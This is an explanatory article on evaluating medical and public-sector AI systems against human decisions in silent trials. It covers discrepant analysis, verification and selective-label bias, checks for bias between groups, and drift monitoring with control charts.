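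Confidence scores make the problem worse. A system like K Health's offers advice only when it is confident enough, so it matters whether its mistakes fall among its most confident answers. Two models can give identical answers but differ in which ones they would withhold. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) compared models on a measure that penalizes confident errors more heavily. Across 108 comparisons, labels for the disagreements were always enough to choose between models on accuracy, but never enough to choose between them on this measure.

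*Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (2023) shows that the same gap in the evidence affects tests that look for the worst-served group. Suppose the system's error rate is one percentage point lower than the human's for one group of patients and two points higher for another. The system may have the lower worst-group error rate if most of the errors they both make are in the first group, but the human may if most are in the second.

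### Re-checking only the disagreements

Laboratory scientists argued about this problem in the 1990s while evaluating DNA-based tests for infections. They compared each new test with an older one, usually knowing that the older test made mistakes. They assumed both tests were right when the results agreed and ran a third test to settle disagreements. This method is called discrepant analysis. Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, called it "a biased and an unscientific method" and challenged claims that it caused little bias in estimates of specificity.

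The bias arises because the third test can turn some of the new test's apparent errors into successes, but nobody checks whether the apparent successes were errors. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) gives an invented example with 3,000 specimens and a perfect third test run on 200 from each of the four groups.

| First two tests | Specimens | Share truly infected |
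|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 1,800 | 95% |
| Only the new test positive | 600 | 40% |
| Only the old test positive | 200 | 15% |
| Both negative | 400 | 15% |

The new test is positive for 1,800 of the 2,000 people who tested positive on the old one, an apparent sensitivity of 90%. Re-testing only the disagreements would raise this to 98.6%, because 240 apparent false alarms are real infections and most of the apparent misses are healthy people. But that figure leaves out the 60 infections that both tests missed and counts as infected 90 healthy people who tested positive on both. Using all four samples, Hawkins and colleagues estimate the true sensitivity at 95.6%.

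In this example, discrepant analysis comes closer to the truth than the original comparison, but Hawkins and colleagues show that it doesn't always. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* finds that the bias usually makes a test look better than it is, and that its size depends on the accuracy of all three tests and the share of abnormal specimens. Sampling the agreements as well need not take many more tests. Hawkins and colleagues used 800 third tests, and calculate that a direct comparison with the same precision would have needed about 1,450.

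*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, says that discrepant analysis is typically not recommended, but AI studies still use it. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies*, Aslam, Phillips and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system on 848 stomach biopsies in Wales. Pathologists diagnosed each case without the AI, and the researchers then compared the diagnosis with the AI's output. They kept the original diagnosis when the two agreed. Otherwise, at least two experts, who knew the AI's output, reviewed the case.

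The study reports that the AI found all 40 cancers, including one that a pathologist had signed off as a benign ulcer. Tissue staining confirmed that cancer, so it is strong evidence that the AI can be useful. The 100% sensitivity is weaker evidence, because a cancer that both the AI and the pathologist missed would count as a correct negative. If 1% of the study's 785 correct negatives for cancer contained a missed cancer, the AI's sensitivity would fall to about 83%.

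One way to estimate shared misses without more reviews is to assume that the AI and the humans miss things independently. For intestinal metaplasia, a change in the stomach lining that can precede cancer, the AI and the pathologists both found 86 cases, the AI alone found seven, and the pathologists alone found five. If their misses were independent, the expected number of cases missed by both would be 7 × 5 / 86, or about 0.4. The true number is probably higher, because tiny or faint patches are hard for anyone to see. Hawkins and colleagues call the assumption of independent errors highly questionable in most cases.

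A laboratory study from the same month handled its disagreements more cautiously. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* reports 86 results on which a new test for respiratory infections disagreed with the existing one. A third test agreed with the new one in 55 of them. The researchers reported this but did not change any scores, because they had run the third test only on disagreements and it could be wrong too.

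### When only some patients get the definitive test

Researchers choose which cases to check in discrepant analysis, but in ordinary care doctors choose, and they usually send the patients who seem most likely to be ill for a biopsy or a scan. Judging a system only on those patients causes verification bias. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) illustrates this with 1,000 invented patients, 100 of whom have a disease. A test detects 80 of them and correctly gives a negative result to 810 of the 900 healthy people. Every patient with a positive result gets a definitive test, but only a tenth of those with a negative result do. Among the patients who get the definitive test, the first test appears to detect 80 of 82 sick people, or 98% instead of 80%, and its specificity appears to be 47% instead of 90%.

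Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. It uses the verified patients to estimate how common the disease is among people with positive results and among people with negative results, then applies those shares to everyone. If T is the test result and D means that the patient has the disease, the corrected sensitivity is

P(D | T+) P(T+) / [P(D | T+) P(T+) + P(D | T−) P(T−)]

In the invented example, this again gives 80%, apart from rounding. It is equivalent to weighting each verified patient by the number of similar patients who did not have the definitive test.

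The correction can be large. Alonzo describes a hospital study in which 487 patients with chest pain had an ultrasound stress test for heart disease, but only 78 went on to have the definitive test. The stress test appeared to catch 74% of heart disease cases among those 78, but the corrected figure was 24%.

That lower figure may also be wrong, because the method assumes that the verified patients were typical of everyone with the same stress-test result. Doctors may have sent a patient with a normal result for the definitive test because something else about that patient worried them. Without any assumption about the 409 unverified patients, the sensitivity could be anywhere from about 10% to 83%.

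In a silent trial, doctors who don't suspect cancer won't order a biopsy, so the hospital's records may make the model's correct warning look like a false alarm. Outcomes can also be missing more often for some groups of patients than for others. Checking a random sample of unverified patients would solve the problem, as it does for agreements, but a team can't order a risky biopsy just to complete a log. It may have to use a safer test or search the patients' records a year later for new cancer diagnoses.

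## Checking for bias between groups

A system can make fewer errors than the incumbent overall and still make more for some groups of people. A team can check for this by splitting the log by group, such as sex, race or first language, and repeating its error estimates for each one. The team needs adjudicated cases from every group, because two groups can have the same disagreement rate even if the system is usually wrong in one and the incumbent is usually wrong in the other.

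Take two invented groups of 1,000 patients each:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 100 | 100 |
| Only the system wrong | 30 | 70 |
| Only the incumbent wrong | 70 | 30 |
| System's error rate compared with the incumbent's | 4 points lower | 4 points higher |

The disagreement rate is 10% in both groups, and the system and the incumbent make the same number of errors across all 2,000 patients. But replacing the incumbent with the system would mean 40 fewer errors in group A and 40 more in group B.

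### What a gap in disagreement can mean

If the system disagrees with the incumbent twice as often in group B as in group A, it may be worse for group B, perhaps because it learned from few such patients. But if the incumbent treats group B badly, a system that treats everyone well will also disagree more often in that group. In that case, a release gate that required equal disagreement rates would favor a system that copied the incumbent's bias.

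The groups may also differ in their share of hard cases. Suppose the system disagrees with doctors on 2% of easy cases and 20% of hard ones in both groups. If 10% of group A's cases and 30% of group B's are hard, the disagreement rates are 3.8% and 7.4%. Comparing cases of similar difficulty removes this gap, but only if the measure of difficulty is fair. If nurses underrate the urgency of group B's symptoms, adjusting for their urgency scores can hide the bias.

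A skewed outcome label can make a biased system look right. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, describes a widely used algorithm for finding patients who needed extra care. It used healthcare costs as a stand-in for need, so fewer Black patients received support. Reviewers would have repeated the mistake if they had settled disagreements by checking which patients later cost more. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* presents consensus recommendations, including that dataset builders identify labels based on such stand-ins or on one person's discretion.

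Researchers can't tell from records alone whether a gap between groups comes from a biased label or a real difference, according to *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*. They can compare the label with another health outcome or ask experts to re-examine some of the records, but they may need a dedicated experiment to settle the question.

### Outcomes that only one decision reveals

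Sometimes the incumbent's decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls this problem from consulting for a company that made small loans. When a loan officer approved a loan that the AI would have refused, repayment records showed whether the borrower defaulted, but there were no such records when the officer refused a loan that the AI would have approved.

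*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named the problem and illustrated it with bail. Researchers can see whether defendants fail to return to court only if a judge releases them. Judges tried to release the defendants who would come back, so those released are not a random sample.

Bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, show how much this can matter in a shadow log. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed a trial of a risk tool that recommended either cash bail or release without a deposit. The tool made a recommendation in every case, but in a random half the judge did not see it. That half amounts to a shadow log of 943 cases.

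| | Tool: release | Tool: cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: release** | 510 | 195 |
| **Judge: cash bail** | 89 | 149 |

The judge and the tool disagreed in 284 cases, or 30%, and the tool was harsher in 195 of them. In those 195, researchers could check whether the person missed court or committed a new crime after release. In the other 89, nobody knows what the person would have done if released without a deposit.

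If all 89 would have behaved well, the judge was wrong every time and the tool was right. If none would have, the reverse is true. The possible values for the gap between their error rates therefore span 2 × 89 / 943, or about 19 percentage points, before allowing for chance. More cases of the same kind would not narrow this range, because the share of unknown outcomes would stay about the same.

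Ben-Michael and colleagues narrowed it by also using the cases where the judge saw the recommendation. They found that the tool alone would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge. The pattern was particularly strong for non-white defendants, although the tool uses neither race nor sex as an input. These results are interim, and the difference was not statistically significant for white defendants or for women on two of the three outcomes.

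Money also affects which outcomes researchers see. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that a defendant who cannot pay bail may stay in jail. If a judge sets the same bail for two people and only the richer one can pay, researchers can see whether that person misses court but not whether the other would have.

### When doctors test one group less

In medicine, the equivalent of release is a test. In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 1,000 patients, 100 of them infected. A silent model works equally well for both groups, flagging 120 patients in each, 80 of whom are infected. Doctors test 80% of the infected patients in group A but only 50% in group B, and the hospital records every untested patient as uninfected.

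| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 120 | 120 |
| Flagged and infected | 80 | 80 |
| Flagged, infected and tested | 64 | 40 |
| Flags that look right in the records | 53% | 33% |
| Flags that are right | 67% | 67% |

A team that trusted the records would conclude that the model raised too many false alarms in group B. It might then raise the alert threshold for that group, so patients whom doctors already test too little would also get fewer warnings.

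Training a model on the same records can cause harm. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, describe a loop in which a model learns from missed diagnoses that a group is at low risk, and doctors who follow the model then test that group even less. If both groups have the same mix of symptoms and the same link between symptoms and disease, the model cannot tell them apart and performs equally well for both, even if one group was tested less. But that model would still look biased when checked against the skewed records.

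In *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) found some evidence of unequal testing between Black and White patients at emergency departments in Boston and Ann Arbor. Before any adjustment, the Boston hospital ran a complete blood count in 69.6% of White patients' visits and 60.5% of Black patients' visits. When the researchers paired visits by patients of the same age and sex, with the same complaint and urgency score, the gap shrank from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7, so case mix seems to explain most of it.

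In the paired Boston visits, the remaining gaps differed by test. Doctors ordered blood cultures, which detect infection in the blood, for 10.3% of White patients and 9.5% of Black patients, but they ordered tests for troponin, a marker of heart damage, for 17.2% of White patients and 19.3% of Black patients. A silent trial of a sepsis model could therefore miss more diagnoses among Black patients, while a trial of a heart attack model could miss more among White patients. The differences are small, and they don't show which group received the right amount of testing. Doctors may have missed infections in Black patients or ordered needless cultures for White patients.

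### Partial remedies and what they assume

One approach is to fill in the missing outcomes from similar cases with known outcomes, as the correction for verification bias in the previous section does. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), this gives a definite answer under two conditions. Among cases that look alike in the data, the decision must be unrelated to the outcome, and every kind of case must have had some chance of receiving the decision that reveals the outcome.

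Both conditions often fail. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that evaluations are misleading when they ignore unrecorded factors that affect both the decision and the outcome. Some cases also never get the decision that would reveal the outcome, as when a defendant is legally ineligible for bail.

Another remedy uses differences in leniency between decision-makers. In an invented example, two judges each receive 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 miss court, and the strict judge releases 800, of whom 140 miss court. Researchers use the algorithm to pick the 100 riskiest of the 900 people the lenient judge released. If 70 of those 100 missed court, jailing them would have left 800 people free and 110 missed appearances, 30 fewer than under the strict judge. Researchers can make this calculation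 because the lenient judge released all 900 people, so their outcomes are known.

Lakkaraju and colleagues used a method of this kind, called contraction. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) also relied on the nearly random assignment of cases to judges in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. In one of their simulations, an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. They report that such gains were possible while reducing racial disparities. These results are much more favourable than Dane County's, but the algorithm and the judges were different.

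Kleinberg and colleagues also point out that judges may care about things the algorithm doesn't predict, such as violent crime in particular or racial inequity, so some disagreements may come from different aims rather than prediction errors.

Contraction works only if judges receive similar cases and differ in how many people they release. It can't be used to assess defendants whom even the most lenient judge jailed, which is a serious gap in a check for bias because a judge who is lenient on average may still be strict with one group. A hospital could try the same method with doctors who order tests at different rates, but it would fail if the sickest patients tended to see particular doctors.

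Random assignment can also help measure the incumbent's bias. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) used random assignment to separate unequal treatment by judges from differences between the defendants.

A third remedy is to treat agreement among experts as evidence. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes that when experts consistently turn down a certain kind of case, researchers can fill in the outcome those experts expected. If every judge would jail a defendant, the researchers assume that the defendant would have reoffended. This is reasonable when the experts are right, but it is a poor way to check for bias. If all the doctors in a hospital wrongly dismiss the same symptom in women, researchers using this method would record the doctors' shared error as the correct outcome.

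When none of these assumptions is believable, a team can report the full range of possible results for each group, as in the Dane County calculation. If the range includes zero, the data don't show which side was more accurate for that group.

### A homelessness model in Allegheny County

A shadow deployment in public services shows how an existing process can miss people without anyone deciding against them. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey and colleagues, 2024) describes work with Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which helps some tenants facing eviction pay the rent they owe. Tenants usually have to call a helpline, prove they are eligible and join a waiting list. The county then considers them in order of application, and some lose their homes before their turn comes.

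The researchers built a model that covers every tenant with a recent eviction case, whether or not the person has called. It predicts who will use homelessness services, such as a shelter, within 12 months. On 1 September 2022 it produced a list of the 100 tenants at highest risk, the number the county could help in a month. The county carried on with its usual process, and a year later the researchers checked what had happened to the people on the list.

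| | People on the list | Later used homelessness services |
|---|---|---|
| Received rental assistance | 12 | 4 |
| Did not receive it | 88 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 22 |

Of the 18 people who used homelessness services without having received assistance, 17 had never asked the county for help. A disagreement log would record that the model proposed helping them and the incumbent did not, but no social worker had reviewed their cases and refused, because the county's process starts with a phone call. The researchers had seen the same pattern in earlier groups of tenants, where about 50 of the roughly 75 people who became homeless within a year had not applied.

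In tests on past data, the model found 55% of the people who became homeless again, but only 4% of those who became homeless for the first time. By contrast, in one earlier group, over 80% of the people who received assistance through the existing process had never been homeless. With the same budget, replacing the waiting list with the model's list would therefore add overlooked people but also move money away from people facing homelessness for the first time.

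The team also used past data, not the shadow run, to check for bias by race and sex. Its two best models were 1.34 and 1.14 times as likely to find a Black person who would become homeless as a white person who would. The team wanted a ratio above one because Black people made up 14% of the county's population but 60% of those who became homeless. For women compared with men, the ratios were 0.9 and 0.87, so the models slightly underserved women.

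The shadow run cannot establish Vajiac and colleagues' claim that the model "would have resulted in proactive assistance to 17 people" whom the county missed. The model did not account for the eligibility rules, so some of the 17 might not have qualified, and others might not have answered an offer of help. The run also does not show that paying their rent would have kept them housed, because none of them received the money.

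The outcomes of the people who did receive assistance don't settle the question either, because there were only 12 of them and they may have been in deeper trouble when they asked for help. A third of them used homelessness services, compared with a fifth of the rest, but this doesn't show that assistance did harm.

There is good evidence that such payments can work. Vajiac and colleagues cite a study in Chicago, where people who called a helpline when money was available were 76% less likely to become homeless over the next six months than people who called when it had run out. But the study only compared people who had called, and its result might not hold for people on a list like Allegheny County's. Many of them have been homeless before or have had a mental health crisis, and rent money might help them less than it helped the callers, or more. The researchers planned a randomized trial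 to find out.

The outcome label could hide another gap between groups. Someone who sleeps in a car or on a friend's sofa and never uses a shelter counts as housed. The county's one-day count found 83% of homeless people in shelters, so the label probably captures most cases there. But if one group avoids shelters more than others, more of the model's correct warnings about that group will be counted as false alarms.

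### Who is in the log

Splitting a log by group can't reveal errors affecting people who aren't in it. The Allegheny County model covers tenants with an eviction case, but not those whose landlords forced them out without going to court. A hospital's log leaves out people who went elsewhere or couldn't afford to come. A log from customers' cars covers the streets where the owners drive, so a district with few owners contributes few cases, even if it has many pedestrians.

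The records must also identify the groups. The Boston hospital listed Hispanic patients separately from Black and White patients, so the study of laboratory tests could not include the hospital's Black or White Hispanic patients. In Allegheny County, the data on non-binary and transgender people were too poor for a comparison.

Driving software might detect some pedestrians, such as children, wheelchair users or people with darker skin, less reliably than others. A disagreement log is badly suited to revealing this because it compares paths rather than detections. If the software fails to notice a child on the pavement, both the software and the driver may plan to go straight on, and the log will show no disagreement. The failure appears in the log only if the child steps into the road or the driver slows down as a precaution.

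Engineers can measure detection more directly by having people mark every pedestrian in a random sample of the fleet's images, then comparing the share the system detected in each group. This doesn't require comparison with a driver's decisions. But it doesn't show whether the car would have braked in time, and it still covers only the streets where the fleet drives.

Small groups are a problem even when the log includes them. If a model catches 90% of the cases in a group, the 95% interval depends heavily on how many cases there were:

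| Cases in the group | Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 60% to 98% |
| 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88% to 92% |

A group's detection rate is calculated only from people who had the condition, and they can be far fewer than the group's patients. In Kwong and colleagues' second silent trial, only six of the obstructed kidneys belonged to girls, so detecting all six is compatible with a true detection rate of about 61%.

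Combining characteristics shrinks the groups further. Non-white women made up 8% of the 1,891 cases in the Dane County trial, or about 150, and the judge saw the tool's recommendation in roughly half of those. A team that finds no significant gap in a group this small has not shown that the system treats the group equally.

Checking many groups creates the opposite risk. With 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, at least one is likely to look significant by chance even if no real gap exists. The study of laboratory tests used a stricter threshold to allow for its 44 comparisons, but this also makes a real gap in a small group harder to detect. A team can reduce this trade-off by naming the most important groups in advance and running the silent period until each has enough cases.

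## Detecting data faults and drift

Conditions can change during a silent period long enough to test small groups. A hospital may replace its ultrasound machines, a carmaker may start selling in a snowier country, or doctors may adopt a new guideline. Any of these can change the log even though the model is frozen, and each needs a different response.

### Repairing the Toronto kidney model

After their model failed its first silent trial, Kwong and colleagues published the result of every repair they tried. They measured performance mainly by AUROC, a ranking score where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

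| Test data | Change | AUROC | Obstructed kidneys caught | Unobstructed kidneys cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of original data | None | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | None | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial | Age and side added as inputs | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial | All ages set to zero | 0.57 | 100% | 0.5% |
| First silent trial | All sides set to zero | 0.54 | 100% | 0.5% |
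| First silent trial | Images converted to the original file format | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial | Model retrained with first-trial data | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

The researchers suspected three causes. The infants in the silent trial were younger, averaging 35 weeks compared with 61 in the original data. Right kidneys made up 42% of the obstructed scans, up from 36%. The images also looked different, even after the same cropping and normalization.

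Adjusting for age and side barely helped. The original images were JPEG files, and the new ones were PNG files. Putting the new images through the same preparation steps made no difference, but saving them as JPEGs and reloading them raised the AUROC to 0.85 for the same infants and kidneys. Without age and side as inputs, the AUROC was 0.84, so they added almost nothing.

The researchers had used the first silent trial to find the fault, so a fair test of the repair needed new patients. The repaired model scored 0.91 in the second trial, which included 711 scans from 202 patients. Some of the improvement over 0.85 may be due to the extra training data or easier cases.

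The model's cut-off for flagging scans recovered less well than its ranking of them. In the second trial, it flagged 73 obstructed scans and about 293 unobstructed ones, so only about one flag in five was correct.

Kwong and colleagues also split the second trial by sex, side, ultrasound machine and postal area. The model identified at least 95% of the obstructed kidneys in every subgroup that had any. It cleared 53% of boys' unobstructed kidneys and 59% of girls'. The paper reports a figure of 48% for left-sided swelling, which contradicts its statement that the model cleared more than half in every group. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because the 75 obstructed scans came from only 28 patients and the researchers treated repeat scans as independent.

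All these results were scored against whether surgeons operated, which stood in for whether the child had an obstruction. The share of scans labelled obstructed fell from 26% in the first silent trial to 11% in the second. The label alone doesn't show whether the second group had milder disease, surgeons had become more cautious about operating, or some children had not yet had their operations.

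### Four causes of a changing log

The Toronto failure came from the data pipeline, the chain of programs that carries data from a scanner or sensor to the model. A disagreement log can also change because the cases have changed, because the same findings now lead to different outcomes, or because people now decide differently.

The disagreement rate is

Σ P(x) × P(a_h ≠ a_s | x)

where P(x) is how common each kind of situation is, and the second term is how often the incumbent and the system disagree in it. A frozen model normally gives the same answer to the same inputs. The rate can therefore change only if different inputs reach the model or people make different decisions. Suppose a new strain makes an infection more dangerous, but patients look the same in the data and doctors treat them as before. The model's predictions become wrong while the disagreement rate stays the same.

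| Cause | What the log shows | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline fault | A sudden change, often at one site or on one device, starting on the date of a technical change | Send the same cases through both pipelines and compare the outputs |
| Changed inputs | A new mix of cases, with similar disagreement rates within each type | Weight the new cases to match the old mix |
| Changed link between inputs and outcomes | Different outcomes at the same risk score, possibly with no change in disagreement | Compare predicted and actual outcomes at each score |
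| Changed human practice | Different decisions at the same risk score, with similar outcomes | Ask people to decide a fixed set of old cases again |

Suppose a model disagrees with doctors on 4% of patients under 65 and 12% of older patients. If older patients rise from 30% to 50% of cases, the overall disagreement rate rises from 6.4% to 8%. Reweighting the new cases to match the original age mix brings the rate back to 6.4%, which shows that the increase came from the change in patients and probably not from a change in the doctors' decisions.

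In a fleet of cars, the location and timing of disagreements can help identify their cause. A misaligned camera affects one car, while heavy snow affects every car in the region. If a new speed limit comes into force, drivers across the country may start to disagree with the software on the same day.

A change in practice is hardest to distinguish from a changed link when the outcome is itself a decision. If the Toronto surgeons had started operating less often, fewer kidneys with a given score would have been operated on, just as if the disease had become milder. To tell the two apart, researchers would need another outcome, such as later kidney function, and even that depends partly on who had surgery.

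### How much of the gap comes from the pipeline

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) measured how much of a difference in a model's performance came from the pipeline and how much from the passage of time. The model estimated hospital patients' daily risk of infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium. It ran silently at the University of Michigan from July 2020 to June 2021, covering 26,864 hospital stays and 188 infections.

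On archived data from the year before, the model's AUROC was 0.778. In the silent trial it was 0.767. The researchers later extracted the records of the silent-trial patients again, this time from the research archive, and the model scored 0.783 on them. The gap between the first two scores therefore splits into two parts:

(0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767) = −0.005 + 0.016 = 0.011

The first bracket compares two years using the same pipeline, and the second compares two pipelines using the same patients. The change of year, which included much of the pandemic, made ranking slightly easier, so the live pipeline accounted for more than the whole gap. But the gap was small, and its 95% interval (−0.033 to 0.056) includes zero, so it could be due to chance.

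The Brier score led to a different conclusion. It is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. It rose from 0.163 to 0.186 between the two years of archived data and was 0.189 live, so time explained nearly all the deterioration. The predicted risks were also far too high to use as probabilities, since giving every patient a risk of 0.7% would have produced a Brier score of about 0.007. El Arab and colleagues describe another study in which the predicted risks became less accurate while the ranking of patients stayed fairly stable, so a team should chart both.

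To find the inputs responsible, Ötles and colleagues replaced one group of live inputs at a time with its archived version. In the first half of the trial, replacing the medication history raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787, the largest gain from any group.

Some of the differences were faults that engineers could repair, such as the two pipelines translating hospital location codes differently. Others arose because records keep changing. Doctors cancel drug orders, and a flag marking a laboratory result as abnormal can appear up to a day after the result. The team switched from using drug orders to using records of drugs given, which change less. But a live model can't use corrections that haven't been made yet, while the archived data already include them, so part of the pipeline gap is leakage in the archived test.

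A model that stops running can be easy to overlook because it produces no disagreements. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic counts the weekly runs of 17 imaging algorithms in clinical use. Two counts fell to zero. In one case, someone had changed the description attached to a type of MRI scan, so the scans no longer reached the algorithm. In the other, a change in the technical architecture had cut off a program that outlines the prostate. Staff corrected the routing for the MRI algorithm and retired the prostate program, whose replacement was already in use.

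### Control charts

Even in a stable system, some weeks produce more disagreements than others. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) applies a distinction from industrial quality control between common-cause variation, which is expected in a stable system, and special-cause variation, which is a sign that something has changed. A control chart plots a measure over time and raises an alarm when the measure crosses a limit that common-cause variation would rarely reach.

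For a weekly disagreement rate, the usual limits are

p̄ ± 3 √(p̄(1 − p̄) / n)

where p̄ is the average rate over a stable baseline period and n is the number of cases in the week. Suppose the baseline rate is 8% and the model covers 400 patients a week. The limits are 3.9% and 12.1%, so 49 or more disagreements would raise an alarm. An unusually low count needs investigation too, because clinicians may have started to see the predictions.

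These limits work well for sudden faults but are slow to reveal a modest, lasting change. If the true rate rises to 11%, each week has only about a one-in-four chance of crossing the upper limit. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is usually faster because it adds up small excesses. Let z_t be the number of standard errors by which week t's rate exceeds the baseline. The running total is

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − 0.5)

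and a common choice is to raise an alarm when it passes 4. Subtracting 0.5 each week keeps ordinary variation from building up. Here is an invented run of five weeks, starting from a total of zero:

| Week | Disagreements among 400 patients | Rate | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 7.5% | 0 |
| 2 | 35 | 8.8% | 0.1 |
| 3 | 43 | 10.8% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 46 | 11.5% | 3.7 |
| 5 | 41 | 10.3% | 4.8 |

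No single week reaches 49 disagreements, but the running total passes 4 in week 5. The team would then look for the cause, starting with the pipeline because it is usually the quickest to check.

If the rate stayed stable, this CUSUM chart would give a false alarm roughly once every six years. A team that kept separate charts for 20 wards or patient groups would get a false alarm about every four months. The limits are also valid only if cases are independent. If one patient can produce ten disagreements in a week, the team should count patients rather than predictions, or the chart will raise too many alarms.

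Feng and colleagues simulated a program that forecasts blood pressure and, starting with the 30th patient, changed how its inputs related to the outcome. A CUSUM chart of the program's errors raised an alarm five patients later. Most real changes are less abrupt. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a study of a tool used by the US Veterans Health Administration, distinguished gradual drift before the pandemic from sudden drift during it and found relatively little gradual drift.

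### Before the outcomes arrive

A chart of prediction errors can only be updated once outcomes are known. If a model predicts death within 30 days, its errors from this week won't be fully known for another month. Feng and colleagues suggest also charting how well the model predicts an earlier outcome, such as five-day survival. The earlier outcome only has to provide a warning, since the team can check the 30-day outcome later.

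Inputs and predictions are available immediately. The Toronto model would have flagged about 38% of scans in its original test data, but it flagged 100% in the silent trial. Charting the percentage of scans flagged would have exposed the fault within days, long before anyone knew which infants would need surgery.

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes this kind of monitoring for chest X-ray software. CUSUM charts, adjusted for patients' age and sex, track whether a program starts reporting a finding more or less often than expected. A winter rise in pneumonia could raise an alarm even if the program was working correctly, so someone would still have to look at the X-rays. At one of the study's two sites, the platform deleted the raw monitoring data after 30 days, before the researchers extracted their study data, so they could not repeat the analysis. A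 team needs to keep the data at least until the outcomes arrive.

Changed inputs don't always harm performance. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that predicted whether blood cultures from emergency patients would reveal an infection. The model ran for a year in Amsterdam without doctors seeing its predictions. The share of patients admitted to hospital fell below its control limits, perhaps because COVID-19 rules and treatment were changing, but the model's three performance measures stayed within their limits.

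This is only limited evidence of stability. The study had about 250 visits a month, about 34 of them with positive cultures, so chance alone would typically move the monthly AUROC by about 0.05 in either direction. The monthly values ranged from 0.68 to 0.86. A large, lasting decline would probably have shown up, but a small one could have gone unnoticed.

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that teams should test separately for changes in the data and for loss of performance. They cite a review that found post-deployment surveillance plans for only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration.

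### Monitoring against radiologists' reports

Radiologists write a report on nearly every scan, often within hours, so hospitals can check an imaging model's output against the reports quickly and with little extra work. In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied 29,766 head CT scans from 14 hospitals that used a commercial detector of bleeding inside the skull. Nine language models each read the report's short conclusion and decided whether it described a fresh haemorrhage.

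The researchers combined these answers in several ways and scored the detector against each combination using the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

| Reference | Detector's score |
|---|---|
| At least five of all nine models | 0.571 |
| The three best models together | 0.558 |
| At least four of the eight open models | 0.556 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.522 |

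The detector and the scans were the same in every row. If a hospital had switched from the nine-model vote to GPT-4o halfway through the year, its records would have made the detector look worse.

Two radiologists also read 1,726 of the reports, including all those where the language models' consensus differed from the detector. They judged 236 of them, or 14%, too ambiguous or incomplete to classify. In the remaining reports, the best single language model found 85% of the haemorrhages described, but it wrongly flagged 28% of the reports that described none. The models would probably do better on ordinary reports, since most of these were ones where their consensus and the detector disagreed. A common mistake was to count swelling or bleeding in the scalp as bleeding inside the skull.

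The radiologists had access to the detector's output when they wrote their reports, so some of their agreement with it may have come from following it. Reports can also be wrong. In *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies*, an AI system and the original reports differed on 162 of 4,946 scans. Expert review confirmed haemorrhages in 62 of these; the AI had missed 33 and the reports had missed 29.

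*Real world validation of an AI-based CT hemorrhage detection tool* found that a detector differed from an expert consensus on 4.17% of scans, and that general radiologists' reports differed from it on 3.03%. Comparing a detector with such reports can still reveal drift, despite their errors, as long as their error rate stays steady.

Language models may not judge consistently. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of programs that write medical notes, in which a language model checked the notes for possible errors. Changing only the model's instructions raised the share of possible errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. The paper recommends regularly re-scoring a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled, which can show whether the language model has changed. Clinicians should also review new cases, because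 a fixed set can't show how well the model handles the current mix of cases. The paper also proposes using CUSUM charts to track how often clinicians disagree with the model.

In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) used a group of other models to check a commercial haemorrhage detector on each scan in real time, without using reports. In a test on 2,919 scans, they used the level of agreement to estimate how far to trust each result. A hospital could chart the weekly share of low-confidence results, though this would not expose errors that the detector and the other models share.

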